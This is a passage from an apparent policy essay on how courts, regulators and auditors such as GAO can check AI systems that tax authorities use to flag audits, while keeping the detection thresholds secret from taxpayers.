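The court's approach to trade secrecy claims offers a way to handle this. The agency must give the disputed information to a court or data protection regulator, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. A judge in a tax case could similarly inspect the model's output and the full file. The judge could then tell the decorator whether any independent evidence supported her bill, without revealing the threshold.

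European taxpayers may not get the same result. The ruling concerned automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, and a flag that only opens an audit may not qualify as one. The GDPR also lets governments restrict the right to an explanation to protect tax collection, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

Much of the information needed to check a sole-basis rule would be of little use to evaders. For example, knowing that reviewers upheld 30% of planted false flags, or that 40% of AI-selected audits ended without a reply, would not help a trader avoid a flag. An authority could publish those figures and tell each taxpayer after her audit whether a model had selected her, while disclosing the thresholds only to auditors and judges.

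GAO's work on the IRS shows that auditors can examine secret systems and still report publicly. GAO reviewed the IRS's entire internal inventory of AI uses, including 65 that were too sensitive to publish or were exempt as research. In a supplement to its report, it then described 57 uses that could be made public.
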